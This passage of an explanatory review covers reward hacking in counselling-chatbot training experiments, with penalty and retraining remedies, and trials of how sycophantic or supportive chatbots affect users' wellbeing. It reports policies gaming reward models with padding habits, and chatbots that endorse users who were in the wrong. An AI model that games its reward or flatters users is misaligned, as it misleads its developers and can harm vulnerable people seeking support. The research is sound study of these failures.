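Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a reply, and $n$ is the number of habits from the current list that the judge finds in the reply. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each habit subtracts half a point.

Suppose Dana tells this chatbot that she has blocked her sister's number. One reply is "Okay, so you've blocked her. What made you do it? And would you rather talk about your sister, or about getting some sleep tonight?" The judge finds three habits in it: filler at the start, stacked questions and a menu of options. The other reply is "That sounds painful. What happened before you blocked her?" It has none of these habits. The reward model's scores are invented, and the advantages are calculated for a group of just these two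 replies.

| Reply | Reward model | Penalties | Training reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so you've blocked her…" | 1.6 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.1 | +0.35 | −0.40 |
| "That sounds painful…" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.35 | +0.40 |

The penalties reverse the order, so training now favours the second reply. But a habit still increases the total reward if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 0.5 corresponds to a reply being preferred 62% of the time over an otherwise equal one. Like COMPEER's correction for repetition, the penalties also have no effect when every reply in a group has the same habit, so it helps to catch a habit early.

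With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.80 at step 200. The average late in training was higher than without penalties on every axis, and the largest difference was 1.14 points, on AI-specific communication quality. The penalised policy led by 0.45 points overall late in training, but its best score was only 0.23 points above the best from ordinary training. Early stopping would therefore have avoided much of the damage, provided the developer had a benchmark good enough to show when to stop.

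Dynalize's policy scored only slightly lower on the reward model itself, at 0.92 compared with 1.00. If these scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the difference corresponds to a preference of about 52% to 48%. The two policies' reward scores were close even though the MindEval judge rated them very differently. This illustrates how a bad habit can spread over 200 steps even when it increases the reward only slightly.

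Dynalize reduced the habits to an average of fewer than two per reply, about the same as at the start of training. "Okay" also spread under Dynalize at first, and declined only after a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't act on a habit until the policy shows it.

It also works better for common habits than for rare ones. Suppose a policy behaves badly only with the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. About 4% of 16-conversation samples would include two or more such users, or one or two of the 40 samples taken during training. GLM 5.2 would then have to detect the pattern among 32 replies, most of them harmless. A company could sample more replies, but it would still depend on the language model to recognise the harm.

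The final reward is still based mainly on the psychologists' preferences, but the researchers used a language model to identify which of the things the psychologists seemed to like were flaws. Most of the model's choices look sensible, but some are debatable. For example, the reward penalises introducing an observation with "tell me if this misses the mark", though a counsellor may have good reason to offer an interpretation tentatively. The researchers don't report asking psychologists to review the list of flaws.

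### Training on several turns

The policy may have hacked the reward model because it was trained on single replies. If it had to continue its own conversations, the reward model would receive several replies in a row starting with "Okay" and might score the later ones lower.

Baldo and colleagues therefore let the policy write up to four replies in each conversation, while another language model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, wrote the patient's messages. The reward was the average of the reward model's scores for the policy's replies. Much as before, the MindEval score rose and then fell without penalties while the reward kept climbing, but the score stayed high when penalties were added. The policy also developed some of the same habits, including stacked questions and questions that offer a choice of answers.

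Two of the 13 penalties from this run concern praise. One describes replies that call an idea "clever" or "perfect" when the user has only agreed to something minor. Such praise is close to sycophancy, but milder than endorsing a harmful decision. No penalty in any of the counselling runs concerns taking the user's side in a dispute, which was the danger in Dana's case. Either the policy didn't do this often enough for it to be detected, or GLM 5.2 didn't classify it as a flaw.

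The experiment shows that giving the reward model more context wasn't enough. It doesn't test multi-turn human feedback, because no psychologist rated these conversations as a whole. The reward model still scored each reply separately, based on learned preferences between replies. The simulated patient's reactions affected the reward only as part of the model's input text. A reward fitted to psychologists' ratings of complete conversations might behave differently.

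### Retraining on the habits

Another remedy is to add examples of the reward model's mistakes to its training data. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs of replies from the training run. The preferred reply in each pair had none of the listed habits and a score in the top quarter, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 samples, fitted a new reward model and used it to train the policy.

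The policy hacked the new reward model too. Its MindEval score again rose and then declined as the reward increased. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so test accuracy did not predict either failure.

The habits listed from this run suggest two reasons. First, the correction created a new weakness. Most of the original penalties were for padding, so the reward model had probably learned to score short replies higher, and the policy began to end conversations with fragments such as "Night." Second, the correction didn't fully remove the old weaknesses. Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different, but at least six of the 15 closely resemble earlier ones, and "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same title.

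The result gives little reason to expect that a reward model can be repaired once and then relied on. But the new pairs came from the old reward model's scores and a language model's verdicts, with no new judgments from psychologists. Asking psychologists to compare the policy's latest replies might have worked better, although new human labels didn't prevent reward hacking at Reflection AI.

### How much depends on the judge

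The evidence that the policy hacked its reward is fairly strong, because the same rise and fall occurred with single replies, with several turns and with the retrained reward model. It also occurred in a separate story-writing task, where the reward model was trained on public data on human preferences. By the end of the policy's training on that task, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. However, each counselling experiment appears to have only one run per condition, and the researchers give no margins of error for the MindEval scores.

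The size of the harm is less certain, partly because Baldo and colleagues used a version of MindEval's instructions that lowers the scores if more than 10% of the chatbot's turns are longer than four sentences. In the original study, adding this rule cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 3.83 to 3.21. That drop is twice the one reward hacking caused here, and both were largest in AI-specific communication quality. The hacked policy's replies had also grown longer, so length alone might account for much of its decline.

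Long replies are a fault in counselling, and one of MindEval's psychologists had to reread some several times to follow them. But if length was the main problem, a simple penalty on long replies might have achieved much of what Dynalize did, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so it could have rewarded the policy for following GLM 5.2's own preferences. To check this, the researchers had two other language models rate the same conversations. Dynalize's late advantage was 0.46 with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. This is reassuring, although GLM 5.2 still played the patients, and neither study compares any of the three judges with psychologists.

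Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiments, because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary. Sword Health also has a commercial reason to make its training methods look good, since it advertises its mental-health model by saying that psychologists preferred it 67% more often than a leading general-purpose AI (Sword Health, 2026). Independent tests of Dynalize would therefore be valuable. The company has less reason to exaggerate how easily a policy can hack the reward model, which makes that part of the study more credible.

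The researchers don't report the most useful test, which would be to ask psychologists, who supplied the original preferences, to compare the hacked policy's replies with those of its earlier versions or of the penalised policy. If the psychologists preferred the earlier replies, that would confirm that the reward model no longer matched their preferences. If they preferred the later ones, the reward model would have been right and the MindEval judge wrong. The misread story about the ice cream makes the first outcome more likely, but a few hundred comparisons would be much better evidence than one example.

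## Trials of what supportive chatbots do for users' wellbeing

Even a psychologist's preference between two replies doesn't measure how a reply affected the person who received it. To find out whether a conversation helped, researchers have to question people afterwards and compare them with others who had a different conversation, or none. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 and found mostly small effects. People's opinions of a conversation at the time often predicted its effect poorly.

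### Agreement and willingness to make amends

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on Reddit disputes where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these disputes. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

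In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how much endorsement changed participants' ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

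| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

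The last two columns resemble the approval and retention signals that companies collect. Training on either would have reinforced the endorsing reply in all three experiments, even though that reply left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence.

These are intentions that participants reported immediately after a single exchange. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and a stated willingness to return, not an observed habit. In the live chat, nobody established that the participants had been in the wrong, so some may have had good reason not to apologise.

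The experiments also lack a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. In this later experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with an agreeing chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. But Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that readers often took them as agreement, which could also explain why the two groups didn't differ.

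### Advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Eight versions of the chatbot differed in their safety instructions, in how actionable their advice was, and in whether they had the person's details. A control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

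Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who were also given advice. Even when the advice had serious consequences, more than 60% followed it. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the chatbot justified it badly.

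The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including measures of depression, anxiety and mood, into one wellbeing score. The table shows differences in how much that score changed from the start of the study, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Right after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
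| Personal advice, chatbot had user's details, against hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed personal advice against didn't follow it | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed hobby advice against didn't follow it | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Only the first two rows compare randomly assigned groups, and they show no lasting benefit from discussing a personal problem. The last two rows look more encouraging, possibly because the people who followed the advice were more motivated to change. They were already doing better right after the chat, before they could have acted on it.

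Asking users whether the advice helped would not have revealed this. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was the same in the hobby group. So even if a company waited two weeks to survey users, training on their answers without a comparison group would reward advice that did no more for them than a conversation about hobbies.

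The trial did find one small benefit. People scored 0.05 higher at follow-up if their chatbot had their personal details than if it didn't, though no higher than the hobby group. The trial found no sign that personal advice caused more harm, as between 6% and 8% of people in each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety.

The result is narrower than the paper's full title, which says that following AI advice "does not improve" wellbeing. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, and the hobby chats temporarily raised wellbeing, so the trial can't show whether personal advice is better than no chat at all. Each person also had only one conversation, and a filter replaced potentially harmful messages.

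Expert approval may be no better a guide to a chatbot's lasting benefit than users' own impressions. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants in total, experts ranked advice from language models above top-voted Reddit advice, including on effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts evidently thought well of GPT-4o, but its advice in the UK trial produced no measurable lasting gain over small talk. The experts judged different advice from that given in the trial, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

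### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

People who use chatbots for support often return many times, so Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated conversations. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that agreed with users, a neutral one, one that challenged users, or no chatbot. All three chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

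The table compares the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the groups' means, measured in standard deviations and shown here without its sign.

| Outcome | Result with the agreeing chatbot | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) | 0.20 |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
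| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 |

With a $d$ of 0.2, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the agreeing group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This difference is small and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication. The agreeing chatbot made people feel better after each conversation, but the chatbots' styles made no difference to emotional wellbeing over the three weeks.

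The finding about effort comes from a separate experiment, in which 592 people had one conversation about a personal problem and then predicted what it would be like to discuss the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood ($d$ = 0.18) and felt less need to talk about the problem further ($d$ = 0.26). Nobody measured whether the later conversations took more effort. The phrase "over time" in the paper's full title fits the results on satisfaction, but not this one.

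In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Preference labels usually record only which chatbot someone chose, so a reward model trained on these choices could not distinguish feeling understood from getting good advice.

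OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also studied emotional use of chatbots in 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one of these studies, *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, as consistent with their own result on emotional wellbeing. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) lists another, by Fang and colleagues, among studies that link AI companion use to greater loneliness on average and to growing emotional dependence in some users. Such a link is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more.

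### A supportive chatbot and a stranger

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a random fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). They completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and on day 15.

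Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing. The university's announcement doesn't give the size of the differences. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told 404 Media that people say they feel less lonely if researchers ask them straight after a chat with an AI. A reward based on how users feel at the end of a conversation would therefore have favoured Sam over the journal, even though the students who talked to Sam were no less lonely two weeks later.

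Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so an LLM judge of empathy would probably have scored its messages higher. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone in return, which a chatbot doesn't allow. The students did respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam. No score for the chatbot's replies could measure this benefit, because it would come from what the user does for someone else.

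After the trial, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine, so continued use was a better guide to loneliness than mood or empathy. But because this compares human partners with a chatbot, it doesn't show that the chatbot people return to most is the one that helps them most.

Other studies have found larger benefits. Singh and colleagues cite two, from 2025 and 2026, in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and one from 2024 in which some Replika users said their chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Differences in when the studies measured effects and who took part could explain some of the disagreement. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, points out that first-year students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults. Chatbots built to treat depression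 or anxiety have been tested in separate trials, but Luettgau and colleagues see no consensus yet on these chatbots' long-term effects.

### When training makes a model warmer

These trials varied a chatbot's instructions, its replies or what people talked to. They didn't compare chatbots trained on different rewards, so they can't show how a given reward affects users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) does examine the effects of training. It found that training for warmth can make models less accurate and more inclined to agree with users, but it measured the models' answers, not the effects on people who relied on them.

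Together with the human trials, this gives some support to each step of the argument that a reward for warmth harms users, but the support comes from different models and different people. In the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of a reply on people's judgment of a dispute depended on whether it endorsed their behaviour, and that friendly and machine-like replies had the same effect. These results suggest that the harm comes from endorsement rather than warm wording. If so, developers could keep a supportive chatbot warm, as long as they could stop it from becoming more agreeable as it becomes warmer. Chi and colleagues' therapist instruction, which increased comfort while reducing endorsement, suggests that this is possible.

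*CoMPASS* also tests models rather than users. A language model played people who became increasingly attached to a chatbot, in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models from four companies. Models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different ones, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that training choices matter more than size. Their two LLM judges ranked the conversations similarly (a correlation of 0.80), but the judges' scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. This makes it hard to say how strongly a particular model encourages attachment.

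### The proposal to train for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A *concierge* does what they ask, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters.

Their main example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who sees a single conversation has no reason to mark the reply down. The person's later regret would reveal the problem, but reports of regret are much rarer than ratings of individual replies. Credit assignment is also harder over weeks than within one conversation, because other events in the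 person's life affect the outcome.

The effect sizes in these trials give an idea of how weak the signal is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two chatbots, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That is 400 for a difference of 0.2, and 6,400 for a difference of 0.05. Changing one reply would usually matter less than changing the chatbot's whole style. Training doesn't need a statistically reliable answer at every update, since errors partly average out, but one person's outcome says very little about one reply. Waiting is costly too. Baldo and colleagues' policy went through 200 updates, which would take more than 11 years if each update had to wait three weeks for its results. Developers could train on stored outcomes instead, but they would then face the problems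 of offline training that Jaques and colleagues met.

Of the three ways Anderson and colleagues suggest to get a usable signal, the least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict how users fare. The most demanding is to follow up with users and compare whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

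A value model falls between these. It learns from past cases to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. In the invented example of Dana and her sister, suppose the model predicts a score of 0.50 for how Dana will be doing in a month, and 0.56 after the chatbot gently disagrees with her. The reply would earn +0.06 at once, even if her mood had dipped. This helps with credit assignment, but someone still has to choose which outcome to predict. A value model is also a learned reward based only on text, so a policy could learn to produce conversations that look like the ones that turned out well.

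One objection is that a company could add instructions or mode buttons to an existing model instead of changing its training. Anderson and colleagues reply that such additions would keep working against what the model learned from approval. The three-week trial offers some evidence for both sides. Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral chatbot from GPT-4o without retraining it, but they needed a second language-model call to remove validating phrases from its replies.

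Follow-up surveys also raise a privacy problem, because companies would collect reports about people's relationships, regrets and mental health. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, and only from users who agree. That protects people better but biases the data. Someone who stopped using the chatbot after bad advice is unlikely to answer its survey, so the reward may omit the worst outcomes.

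One objection to training a chatbot to improve people's lives is that it will be paternalistic and lecture them. The proposed answer is to let users choose the chatbot's role, give them a short reason for any disagreement, and allow them to overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels would still steer people. Most people in the blind test also preferred the agreeing chatbot, so many would probably never switch on a mode that challenges them, and those who did could switch it off as soon as it became uncomfortable. Making the mode compulsory would reach more people, but it would make the charge of paternalism much harder to answer.

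Someone then has to decide what counts as wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one theory. They suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside measures suited to each decision. These measures can conflict. If Dana makes peace with her sister and takes on more of their father's care, her relationship may improve while her life becomes more exhausting. The reward would depend on how much weight the developer gives to each, and on whether the sister's wellbeing counts too. Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to apologise as a harm, but an apology may help the person who receives it more than the user, whose wellbeing the chatbot is meant to improve.
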